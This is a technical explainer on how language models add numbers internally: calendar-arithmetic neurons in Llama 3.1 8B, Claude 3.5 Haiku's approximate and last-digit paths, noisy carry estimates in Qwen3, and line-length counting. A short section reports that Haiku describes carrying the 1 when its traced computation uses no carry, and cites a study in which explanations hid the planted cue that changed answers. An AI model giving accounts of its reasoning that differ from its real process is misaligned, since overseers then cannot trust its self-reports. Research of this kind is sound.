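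These errors are only a hint, because they depend on the model and the prompt. Llama 3 8B made almost no mistakes on months when Engels and colleagues used different wording and compared only the scores of month names. When Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B about a pregnant woman's due month, its accuracy fell to 19%.

Llama also did poorly on explicit remainder problems, such as (6 + 8) mod 12, even with sums no larger than those in the calendar questions. So it doesn't seem to answer calendar questions with a general routine for remainders.

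### Locating the sum

Feucht and colleagues next looked for where the model combines the two inputs. They began by replacing whole vectors at the last token. The number of months reaches that token at about layer 15, the starting month follows a few layers later, and the answer appears at about layer 18.

To separate the pieces of information within a single vector, they used distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The method needs a hypothesis about which values the model computes, here the starting month, the step and the answer. It then searches for a small subspace that holds one of them. For the starting month, the search works as follows:

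1. Run the model on two questions, such as "two months after April" and "six months after October", and save the last token's vector at one layer.
2. In the vector for the April question, replace the part inside a trial subspace with the same part of the October vector.
3. Work out what should happen if the subspace holds only the starting month. The question becomes "two months after October", so the answer should be December.
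4. Adjust the subspace, but not the model, to make December more likely.
5. Repeat this for thousands of pairs of questions, then test the final subspace on new pairs.

The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test pairs for which Llama gives the predicted answer. Feucht and colleagues trained their subspaces on 3,584 pairs and tested them on 512, using only questions that Llama answers correctly. The subspaces had at most 16 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions.

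The method searches for directions rather than neurons because a network can spread one value over several neurons. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose weights rotate two inputs by 20°, so that each of its two neurons carries a mixture of both. Swapping one neuron's value between runs gives wrong predictions. If the experimenter first rotates the coordinates back by 20°, each input has its own direction and swapping works perfectly.

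In Llama, the searches for all four tasks pointed to the MLP in layer 18. The table gives the accuracy of the best subspace for each value, just before or after this MLP.

| Task | Starting value (before) | Step (before) | Result (after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93% | 98% | 85% |
| Weekdays | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Hours | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Ordinary addition | 62% | 64% | 97% |

After the MLP, the success rate for changing the starting month alone drops by about 80 percentage points. The drop matters because a subspace that seems to hold a result may hold only the inputs to it. In one language model, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that appeared to represent a relation between two words but contained the two words separately. If Llama still had to combine the month and the step after layer 18, swapping the month there should still change the answer.

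Training a subspace to change the answer can also succeed for the wrong reason, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The search may find a direction with two unrelated parts. One part differs between the two questions but has no effect on the output. The other could affect the output but normally stays constant. Swapping along the combined direction then activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is less likely in the residual stream, where Feucht and colleagues made their swaps, but still recommend looking for independent evidence.

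Feucht and colleagues also checked whether the answer lies on a ring when it first appears. They found a ring across the layers at the token for the starting month or day. At the last token, they could not reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs. They searched only the five directions of greatest variation, so they could have missed a smaller ring. Engels and colleagues saw the answer's ring in Mistral 7B only after subtracting the traces of the inputs. The failure to find a ring in earlier layers is therefore weaker evidence than an experiment that reveals the number itself.

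### Bringing out the hidden number

Feucht and colleagues tested whether Llama represents the ordinary sum at this point by moving activations from calendar questions into plain addition problems. They replaced only the part of each activation inside the subspaces for the two tasks' results.

Swapping activations from "six months after August" into an addition prompt tends to make Llama answer 14 (6 + 8), whatever numbers the prompt contains. Questions with the same answer but different sums produce different numbers. For example, sums of 3 and 15 both mean March, but the first produces 3 and the second produces 15. A representation that repeated every 12 would produce the same number for both. The swap also never raised the probability of a month name, so at this stage the subspace seems to contain a number and not yet a month.

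For questions that Llama gets wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still revealed the correct sum (here, 30) in 63% of interventions. In these cases, the model can add correctly but fail to find the right month.

The output was sometimes 100 too high, for example 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that, because the sums in calendar questions are always small, Llama doesn't represent their hundreds digit. 14 and 114 also have the same position on every cycle whose period divides 100, so those cycles can't distinguish them.

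The opposite swap also worked. Putting activations from "6 + 8 =" into month questions made Llama answer February, regardless of the month in the question. The swap succeeded at least 40% of the time on all three calendar tasks, and for months its success rate was close to Llama's normal accuracy on sums of the same size. This is the best evidence for a shared adder, because Llama's later layers process a sum from plain arithmetic as if it came from a calendar question.

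Weekdays fit less neatly, since people don't agree on which day is number 1. Activations from weekday questions produced numbers that were consistently 4 higher than they would be if Monday were 1, which implies that Monday is 5. But in a later steering experiment, Feucht and colleagues got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They call this "messy" and don't claim to know how Llama numbers the days.

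### Steering months with probes trained on sums

The swaps show that the model holds a number but not how it represents that number, so Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain additions only. For each period *T* from 1 to 150, one probe predicts the sine of the sum's angle, 2π(*a* + *b*)/*T*, and another predicts the cosine. The clearest periods were 2, 5, 10 and 20. Longer periods gave a strong but blurred signal, and the researchers chose 50 and 100 from among them, partly because they suit a base-10 system. When they applied the same probes to calendar questions at layer 18, the intermediate sums formed circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

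They then used the probes to change the sum. For "four months after March", the sum is 7 and the answer is July. To get June, they set each cycle to its position for 6, which is 0° for period 2, 72° for period 5 and 216° for period 10. For one cycle, the new vector is

**h** + (α*r* sin θ − *s*) **w**_sin + (α*r* cos θ − *c*) **w**_cos

Here **h** is the original vector, *s* and *c* are the current readings of the two probes, and **w**_sin and **w**_cos are the probes' directions, scaled to length 1. The target angle is θ, and *r* = √(*s*² + *c*²) is the cycle's current radius. The factor α controls the strength of the change.

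Averaged over all questions, steering moved the model's probability to the intended month, day or hour. The probes weren't trained on calendar questions, so this supports the idea that the tasks share one number system. However, Feucht and colleagues set α to 10, which makes each circle ten times its natural size. Results also varied by question, with steering working for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January". Goodfire's summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete". The later layers respond to these cycles, but they probably also use other information that cycles of normal size don't override.

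### The 28 addition neurons

Each neuron in Llama's gated MLPs has a gate vector **g**, an up vector **u** and a down vector **d**, and it adds

SiLU(**g** · **h**) × (**u** · **h**) × **d**

to the stream. SiLU is a smooth function that barely changes large positive values and brings large negative ones close to zero. The down vector fixes the direction in which the neuron writes.

Feucht and colleagues looked for neurons in layer 18 whose down vectors lie largely within the subspace for the sum. Using a threshold they chose by eye, they found 28, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. These 28 included all the neurons that passed the same threshold for months and weekdays, and all but one of those that passed it for hours.

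The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The response of a period-5 neuron repeats each time the sum grows by 5, and the neuron writes to the plane that holds the period-5 cycle. The groups write in perpendicular directions, so their outputs don't interfere with each other. The two period-100 neurons matter only for plain addition, where sums can be larger.

In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons read mainly one input through the gate vector and the other through the up vector. In one period-5 neuron, the gate reading is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00, and the up reading is high when the step is 1 more than a multiple of 5, such as 6 or 11 hours. The product of the two readings is large only when both conditions hold, so the neuron helps to signal that the sum is also 1 more than a multiple of 5.

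Adding angles requires this kind of multiplication, which Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. It is visible in single neurons in Llama, although Feucht and colleagues don't test whether the products follow the formulas exactly. The other neurons use both vectors to read both inputs, as all 28 do in plain addition. These neurons can also multiply the inputs, because the square of *x* + *y* includes 2*xy*.

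Two neurons handle period 2. One responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. They push the residual stream in opposite directions. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two neurons, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, for example from February to January and March. The period-2 cycle therefore helps the model separate adjacent numbers.

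To test the 28 neurons as a group, the researchers set them to zero, then restored them and set all the other neurons in the layer-18 MLP to zero. The calendar results in the table are for steps within one cycle, and the normal accuracies differ slightly from the earlier ones.

| Task | Normal | Without the 28 | Only the 28 in layer 18 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
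| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |

These 28 neurons account for most of the layer-18 MLP's contribution to performance on these tasks. They don't do the whole calculation, since all the other layers stayed intact and, even without the 28, the model did better than chance. When only the 28 remained in that MLP, most new addition errors involved two large numbers, which suggests that the threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

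### Adding 18 and 4 on several cycles

For "four hours after 18:00", the model has to add 18 and 4. Each group of neurons has its own cycle and computes the sum's position on it. The table gives each position as a remainder, with its angle in brackets.

| Period | Position of 18 | Position of 4 | Position of the sum | Numbers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (0°) | 0 (0°) | 0 (0°) | All even numbers |
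| 5 | 3 (216°) | 4 (288°) | 2 (144°) | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
| 10 | 8 (288°) | 4 (144°) | 2 (72°) | 2, 12, 22, 32, … |
| 20 | 18 (324°) | 4 (72°) | 2 (36°) | 2, 22, 42, … |

Several neurons can produce the right angle together. For example, on the cycle of period 5, six neurons each write an arrow with a fixed direction and a length and sign that depend on the inputs. When Feucht and colleagues added these arrows for the real activations, the total pointed roughly to position 2. The groups for periods 2, 10 and 20 also pointed to the correct positions.

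These four cycles can't distinguish 22 from 2, and both are valid hours. Periods of 50 or 100 could separate them, but the neurons with those periods were almost inactive on this question. The 28 neurons therefore don't fully explain why Llama answers 22:00 rather than 02:00. Llama may get the rough size of the sum from long-period neurons that the search missed, or from a straight-line representation of the number like the one in the helix.

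### What the ring does

Engels and colleagues changed Llama 3 8B's answers by moving the starting month around its ring, a result consistent with either base-10 addition or rotation around the ring. They made the change at the month's own token in early layers, before attention heads copy the month to the last token. Later layers would then reach the same answer whether they converted the new month to a number and added or rotated it around the ring.

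Their experiment does show that the ring matters, because a position on it was enough for the later layers to identify the month in the question. The ring can serve as a label that the model later converts to a number. This fits the evidence from Gupta and colleagues that the starting day behaves like seven separate states, because positions between the days don't need to mean anything if the ring is a label.

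A ring for the answer appears only after Llama has begun converting the sum back to a day or month. Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model along this ring, so their smooth results don't show how it adds. Engels and colleagues took the ring they found at layer 25 of Mistral as a sign that the model might add angles on a calendar cycle. In Llama, the ring appears too late to be used for the addition. Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B, so Mistral may work differently.

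Goodfire suggests that Llama reuses its adder because a network has a limited number of weights, so training favours one mechanism that serves several tasks. That is plausible, but the experiments don't test it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, by the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026), calls the circuit "truly general and reliable" and argues that it is a reason to trust Llama on new addition-like questions, as long as the circuit controls the output. On calendar questions it often doesn't, because Llama can compute the right sum and still name the wrong month.

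Feucht and colleagues tested only questions that count forwards. Llama may use a different method to work out what month comes four months before July, or how many months separate July from September. They also did not work out how the later layers turn 14 into February, although many of the model's errors seem to arise in that step.

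## Adding with one approximate path and one exact last-digit path

In Llama 3.1 8B, short cycles determine the last digit of a sum, but the model needs something else to determine its rough size. Researchers at Anthropic found separate features for each task in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92 while another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. Ameisen and colleagues describe this circuit and the method for finding it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper published the same day, examines the same features in other kinds of text.

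### Drawing the graph for one sum

Both papers rely on attribution graphs, here for the prompt "calc: 36+59=". The features in the graph come from a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse dictionary of 30 million features that imitates Haiku's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer. If the reading passes a threshold, the feature becomes active and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A single feature can therefore represent a step that the real model repeats over several layers.

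The graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible next tokens, and error nodes, which hold whatever the dictionary failed to reproduce. An arrow from feature *s* to a later feature *t* has the weight

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

Here *a*(*s*) is the activity of *s* on this prompt, and *w*(*s* → *t*) is how much one unit of that activity adds to the input of *t*. The researchers hold the attention shares and the rescaling of vectors at their values from the real run, so the route between two features involves only scaling and adding. The arrows into a feature therefore sum exactly to its input.

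A full graph can have millions of arrows. An automatic step removes the nodes with the least influence on the answer. The smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand and label each group.

### Plotting each feature over 10,000 sums

Feature labels are unusually reliable for two-digit addition because researchers can test every case. Ameisen and colleagues ran the prompt with all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activity at the "=" token on a 100-by-100 grid. A feature for "one of the numbers is near 36" appears as a band parallel to an axis. A feature for "the sum is near 92" appears as a diagonal band, since pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. Features for last digits appear as a regular grid of dots.

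The plots showed that several labels were wrong. The researchers had labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" because, in ordinary text, numbers ending in 5 tended to appear after it activated. Its plot showed that it responds only when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Of the 10,000 pairs, 1,000 have a sum ending in 5, and only 200 of those meet this condition.

With corrected labels, the graph for 36 + 59 looks like this:

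| Step | Approximate path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the numbers | One is near 36, the other near 60 | One ends in 6, the other in 9 |
| Combine them | "Near 36 plus near 60" | "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" |
| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Both paths feed a feature for sums whose last two digits are 95, and the model writes 95. Counting two paths is a simplification, since Ameisen and colleagues count three by splitting the approximate one into a coarser and a finer version.

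They call the features in the middle row lookup-table features, since each one pairs a condition on the inputs with a fact about the sum, like an entry in a memorised addition table. The dictionary needs this extra step because a feature only adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. Suppose a single feature detected sums ending in 5 directly from the two last digits. It would have to be active for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. But the feature's total input across those two sums is the same as its total across 6 + 8 and 7 + 9, since both pairs of sums use the same four digits. If the first two sums put the feature above its threshold, at least one of the other two must as well, so it would also be active for a sum ending in 4 or 6. One set of features therefore has to detect particular combinations before another can respond to every sum ending in 5.

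This argument doesn't apply to the gated MLPs in Llama, where each neuron multiplies two readings. The lookup table may therefore reflect the design of the dictionary as well as the model's own method, which Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why an estimate within five is enough

Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the model has the last digit right, the estimate only has to be less than 5 away from the sum. For 36 + 59, the nearby candidates are 85, 95 and 105. An estimate of 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the answer is 95. Any estimate between 90 and 100 gives the same answer.

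If the estimate is off by more than 5, the answer is off by 10. When the correct sum is 95, for example, an estimate of 89 leads to 85 and an estimate of 101 leads to 105. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's wrong answers were usually exactly 10 too low or too high. Haiku made no mistakes on the 10,000 sums, so its estimate must always have been close enough. An 18-layer research model with similar but less precise features got 98.6% of them right.

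The method uses the estimate instead of carrying. The tens digits alone would not be enough, because a number in the thirties plus one in the fifties can be anything from 80 to 98, which includes both 85 and 95. School addition distinguishes these two sums by whether there is a 1 to carry. Haiku uses its approximate features instead, since "near 36" and "near 60" contain some information about the units as well as the tens.

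### Suppressing one path at a time

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed groups of features in Haiku itself. They set each feature to the negative of its normal activity, because setting it to zero often had too little effect.

| Suppressed features | Effect on Haiku's answer |
|---|---|
| One number ends in 6 | 98 |
| One number ends in 9 | 91 |
| "Ends in 6 plus ends in 9" | Spread over a range of about 5 numbers |
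| The sum ends in 95 | Spread over a wider range |

Suppressing either last-digit feature disabled the rest of the last-digit path and left the approximate path mostly intact. Suppressing the approximate features did the reverse. The two paths therefore work largely independently until they meet.

The third row also suggests how precise the estimate is. Without the lookup feature for the last digit, the remaining features still narrow the sum to about five neighbouring numbers. A range of ten consecutive numbers would be enough, because only one of them has the correct last digit.

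The individual answers are harder to explain. Ameisen and colleagues point out that 98 would be expected if the model added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The 98 isn't fully explained either, because if the estimate were really 92, the nearest number ending in 8 would be 88. Either the label "near 92" must be imprecise, or other features must raise the answer. The graphs include features for numbers that start with 9, which may be part of the reason.

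Each graph covers only one sum, so to see whether the circuit is general, the researchers examined the direct connections between features, which are the same for every prompt. They kept only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, and most of the connections among them made sense. For instance, features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" and "ends in 7 plus ends in 8" both feed features for answers ending in 5.

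A number helix could produce these features, as it could the rule-like neurons in Llama 3 8B. The features separate a number's size from its last digit, much as the long and short waves do in GPT-2 XL. Ameisen and colleagues see their features as roughly the high- and low-precision parts of the method Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed. They note exceptions, such as the features for numbers starting with 9, which a few cycles cannot describe. They did not look for a helix in Haiku, so the link between the features and a helix is an inference.

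Many of the features that Ameisen and colleagues found are rules of thumb like those Nikankin and colleagues described, and almost none represents the complete answer before the last layers. But later rules build on the results of earlier ones, so Ameisen and colleagues suggest the term "graph of heuristics" instead of "bag of heuristics".

### The same feature outside arithmetic

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a table of astronomical measurements, each lasting 38 or 39 minutes. One measurement started at minute 6, so the model had to predict that it ended at about minute 45. They also found it active in a column of costs that rose by about 9 thousand dollars per row, where the entry after 26 thousand started with 35.

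The most surprising case is predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. The citation mentions neither 1959 nor 1960, so the model has to recall the starting point. The graph for this prediction contains five kinds of feature also found in the plain sums. It also contains one group of features for journals founded around 1960 and another for journals founded in years ending in 0.

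Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9". The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit. This is better evidence than the feature's activity alone, because a feature could be active in a citation without affecting the year. The result shows that Haiku reuses one addition mechanism for different tasks, as Llama does for calendar questions. Lindsey and colleagues did not find out how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition.

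The model can also use the result of a lookup as an intermediate step. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Haiku correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 push the model towards writing 9. But other features detect that the expression has a further step, and when these are active, the same 4 + 5 features also drive the multiplication.

### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku, in ordinary English, for the sum of 36 and 59 and then for a brief explanation of how it got the answer. The explanation described adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens. The graph for Haiku's answer contained the same features as the graph for the bare sum, with no sign of a carry. The explanation is partly right, since Haiku does look up 6 + 9, but the model estimates the size of the whole sum instead of adding the tens digits and a carried 1.

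Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a likely reason why Haiku's explanation of addition differs from its method. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, which describe carrying. It had to learn to add without such explanations, so training could produce a method other than carrying.

The model also computes its explanation separately, after it has given its answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) measured how far such explanations can depart from a known cause. Each multiple-choice question included a statement that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet in three of the four models tested, the explanations gave the expert's view as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases.

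Eftekharizadeh points out that the model might draw on a cause while writing its explanation and never name it. Leaving out the cause therefore doesn't prove that the model invented the explanation from the answer alone. Lindsey and colleagues traced Haiku's answer but not its explanation, so they can't tell whether the addition features influenced the words "carried the 1".

How much the mismatch matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs, and argues that models' explanations often do. By that standard, Haiku's account does well on ordinary sums, because carrying and the two-path method give the same answers, but it would not help predict that suppressing the 6 gives 98. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*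 (2025) explores whether further training can make such accounts match the model's internal computation more closely.

### How far to trust the graph

An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model, so it is a hypothesis about the model itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the substitute to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse studied in place of a human. Two systems can give the same outputs by different mechanisms, so the graph can be wrong about the model even when the substitute's outputs match the model's.

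Experiments on the real model help, but not all of their results are informative. With the attention shares fixed, suppressing one feature almost has to reduce the features it feeds directly, so it is more informative to check whether later effects, and above all the answer, change as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues tested this more broadly by making the same small disturbance in the 18-layer research model and its substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to 0.8. The match got worse with every further layer.

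The graph can also miss parts of the computation, because Haiku's dictionary reconstructs the MLPs' outputs with an average error of 21.7%. A carry that the dictionary failed to capture would be hidden in the error nodes, so the absence of a carry from the graph is weaker evidence than the interventions.

Because the graphs take attention as given, they can also leave out the most important step. For example, Haiku picks option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph shows the model copying the letter B from the list of options, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. This is less of a problem for 36 + 59, since the attention heads mainly have to bring two numbers to the "=" token.

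Outside tests of the method give mixed results. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied it to GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should complete with a later year. Earlier research had traced this ability to neurons that boost years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire found sensible features, including several that boost large numbers. But some boosted the same years whatever the starting year was, including one that supported 62 even when the war began in 1790. The substitute therefore seems to divide the computation differently from the neurons.

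The addition circuit is also an example chosen from the analyses that worked. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and people at Anthropic spent a few hours on each graph. No comparable study of addition in a newer commercial model appears to have come out by early December 2026. Software such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) lets outsiders build the same kind of graph for open-weight models, but not for Haiku.

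### Estimating the carry in long sums

Unlike 36 + 59, longer sums require a model to determine whether the columns further right will produce a carry before it writes the first digit. This is because the model writes its answer from left to right, while carries move from right to left.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues studied this in *The Shape of Addition*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They gave 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. Qwen3 uses one token per digit, so they could examine the model's activations just before it wrote each digit of the answer.

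Each digit of the answer depends on the column sum, which is the total of the digits in that column, and the carry from the columns to its right. With three numbers, the carry can be 0, 1 or 2. Adding the carry to the column sum and keeping the last digit gives the digit to write.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model gets the column sum almost exactly but only estimates the carry, using a continuous quantity they call the carry potential:

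Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the column sum one place to the right, *r*₂ is the sum two places to the right, and so on. Rounding Φ down gives the true carry.

In 123 + 392 + 136, the column sums are 5 for the hundreds, 14 for the tens and 11 for the units. For the hundreds, Φ = 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the digit is 5 + 1 = 6, as in the correct answer, 651. Ignoring the hundreds digits, adding 23 + 92 + 36 = 151 and dividing by 100 also gives Φ.

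### Rounding a noisy number

Wen and colleagues suggest that the model's estimate of Φ contains random noise, and that it makes a mistake when the noise pushes the estimate past a whole number. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of an error is

*P*(error) = *Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ)

δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, and *Q*(*z*) is the chance that a bell-curve variable lands more than *z* standard deviations above its average. The first term covers carries that come out too low, and the second covers those that come out too high.

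Fitting this formula to Qwen3-4B's errors gave a σ of about 0.05. At that noise level, a potential Φ of 1.51 is almost ten standard deviations from the nearest whole number and should practically never cause an error. The predicted error rate is 2% when Φ is 0.10 from a whole number and 16% when it is 0.05 away. The measured rates followed this pattern, high near whole numbers and low between them, with an R² of 0.80.

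One of the model's mistakes shows the mechanism. The correct answer to 651,507,672,825 + 369,229,089,834 + 294,552,136,401 is 1,315,288,899,060. The model wrote the first six digits correctly, then a 9 instead of an 8. In that column, the digits 7, 9 and 2 add up to 18. The digits further right add up to 899,060, so Φ is 0.90 and the carry should be 0. The model wrote the digit that a carry of 1 would give. An error of only 0.1 in its estimate of Φ would be enough to cause this.

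A carry that is wrong by 1 makes the digit wrong by 1. At the position that Wen and colleagues examined most closely, 657 of 705 errors (93%) were of this kind. The noise (σ) also grew when there were more numbers to add, from 0.05 for three to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the formula predicts errors in about 5% of cases even when Φ is exactly halfway between two whole numbers.

Qwen and Haiku both combine an exact part with an approximate one, but their approximate parts have different margins for error. Haiku's estimate of a two-digit sum can always be off by almost 5 in either direction. Qwen's margin depends on the problem. If Φ is 1.51, even a poor estimate gives the right carry, but if Φ is 0.99, the estimate has to be accurate to within 0.01.

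The evidence for the exact path is good but not perfect. A probe on the final layer read the last digit of the column sum with 98.6% accuracy. A stricter probe for the whole column sum, from 0 to 27, was 89% accurate on a set in which half of the model's answers were wrong, so some of the model's mistakes probably come from the column sum.

Wen and colleagues also tried to change the carry. They took cases in which the column sum ends in 3, so a carry of 1 gives the digit 4 and a carry of 2 gives 5. They pushed final-layer activations along the line between the averages for these two states. Of four examples, the two the model had got wrong (Φ = 1.96 and 2.00) switched digits after small pushes of 0.1 and 0.3. The two it had got right (Φ = 1.62 and 2.36) needed pushes of about 0.5.

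This result is consistent with a continuous carry, but it is weak evidence that the model computes with one. The final layer determines the next token, so moving its activations from the average for "4" towards the average for "5" should favour 5 whatever the model did earlier. Activations near the boundary would also switch first under almost any explanation.

The pattern of errors has another possible explanation. A model that added the next column or two exactly and guessed about the rest would also make most of its mistakes near whole numbers, because the distant columns can change the carry only there. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found the circuit that does the calculation.

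### Checking the digit against the carry

If the model has a good column sum and a usable estimate of Φ, one can check its output against them. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the last digit of the column sum and another to read Φ. Before the model writes a digit, their method lists every carry possible if the reading of Φ is off by up to 0.1. It accepts the digit if adding one of these carries to the column sum would produce it. Otherwise, it substitutes the digit the two readings imply.

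Suppose the second probe reads Φ as 0.88 in the failed sum above. The true value could be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.98, so the only possible carry is 0, and the method changes the 9 to an 8. If the probe reads 0.95 instead, the range extends past 1, so a carry of 1 is also possible and the method leaves the incorrect 9 unchanged.

The next table compares this check with a simpler method that trains a probe to predict the correct digit and directly replaces the model's output with the probe's prediction. Qwen3-8B added twelve-digit numbers, and the other two models added ten-digit ones.

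| Model | Digits right, before and after the check | Whole answers right, before and after the check | Whole answers right with direct replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 86.3% → 89.6% | 28.1% → 32.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.9% → 84.9% | 31.7% → 35.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.3% → 94.6% | 56.3% → 57.1% | 64.4% |

In Qwen3-4B, the check corrected 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the right ones unchanged. When it made no allowance for error in Φ, it corrected 44% of the wrong digits but changed so many right ones that only 23.2% of whole answers were correct, fewer than without the check. Noisy readings of Φ would produce this result.

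The gains show that the final layer often contains enough information to correct a wrong digit, but not that the model stores this information as a carry potential. Wen and colleagues regard the gains as support for their theory because the check uses only information from the model's activations. But direct replacement uses the same activations and doesn't account for carries, and it got more whole answers right in two of the three models.

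In a further test, replacing the probe's carry reading with the true carry raised the share of correct digits from 86.7% to 96.0%. Using the true column sum instead raised it to 90.5%. The carry reading is therefore the less reliable of the two, although some of its noise may come from the probe rather than the model.

### Looking for a separate carry

Other researchers have looked for a carry that they can switch on and off, with little success. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested whether a Llama model has a separate variable for "carry the one" in two-digit addition. It used the subspace search that Feucht and colleagues later applied to calendar questions. The search seemed to find the carry at the last token in the middle layers, but the subspace probably held the tens digit of the answer, because changing the carry always changed that digit in the pairs of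 sums used for the test. With randomly chosen pairs, where the two were no longer linked, the search failed completely.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied carries in Olmo 3 7B, an open-weight model with released versions from successive stages of training. Probes could read the carry into each column at every stage Dalton tested, but attempts to change the carry rarely produced the predicted answer. Dalton chose pairs of sums in which a different carry should change only one digit of the answer. Swapping a learned subspace produced exactly the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 pairs in the earliest version and 12.5% in the final one, while replacing whole activations never produced it.

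This is a stricter test than the steering in Qwen3-4B, where any switch from one digit to the next counted as a success. The failures show that being able to read a carry with a probe is poor evidence that the model adds by carrying. Olmo may still have an internal carry, because Dalton may have intervened in the wrong place or the carry may be spread over many tokens.

When Olmo works through a sum in text before answering, later tokens can attend to the carry it has written, so the written carry can be part of the calculation. Dalton blocked attention to individual statements in this text and measured how much the model's later predictions changed. In the final version, blocking statements that used a carry had a larger effect than blocking randomly chosen ones. Haiku, by contrast, gave its account of carrying after it had answered, so that account could not have helped it reach 95.

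## Counting the characters in a line of text

To continue text that wraps at a fixed width, a language model has to work out how many characters the current line already contains. Unlike the numbers in an arithmetic problem, this count isn't stated in the prompt. Training data includes many examples of fixed-width text, since old emails, chat logs, court rulings and source code often use it. To predict the next line break, a model has to compare the room left on the line with the length of the next word. People can do this at a glance, but a model receives only an identifying number for each token, which doesn't show how many characters the token has.

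Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves this problem. One of their prompts has lines of at most 50 characters, and its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The next word, "aluminum", would add nine characters, including the space, and bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46 characters.

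For larger tests, the researchers removed the line breaks from varied prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. They placed breaks only between words, so most lines end a little short of the limit. At a width of 40, the first line of the Gettysburg Address stops after 34 characters because "fathers" would not fit. Haiku has to infer the limit from the lines it has already read. By the third line, it predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at all widths.

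### Ten features that cover the line

The character count at a token is the number of characters since the last line break, including the token itself. It is 42 at "called" in the aluminum prompt. To find out how Haiku represents this number, Gurnee and colleagues trained a crosscoder with ten million features and averaged each feature's activity at every character count. The average activity of ten features in the early layers rose and fell smoothly as the count increased.

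Each of the ten features is active over a range of character counts. At the word "called", for example, one active feature covers roughly 35 to 55 characters and another covers 45 to 65. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate the count more precisely than either range alone. As the line grows from 45 to 55 characters, the first feature weakens and the second strengthens.

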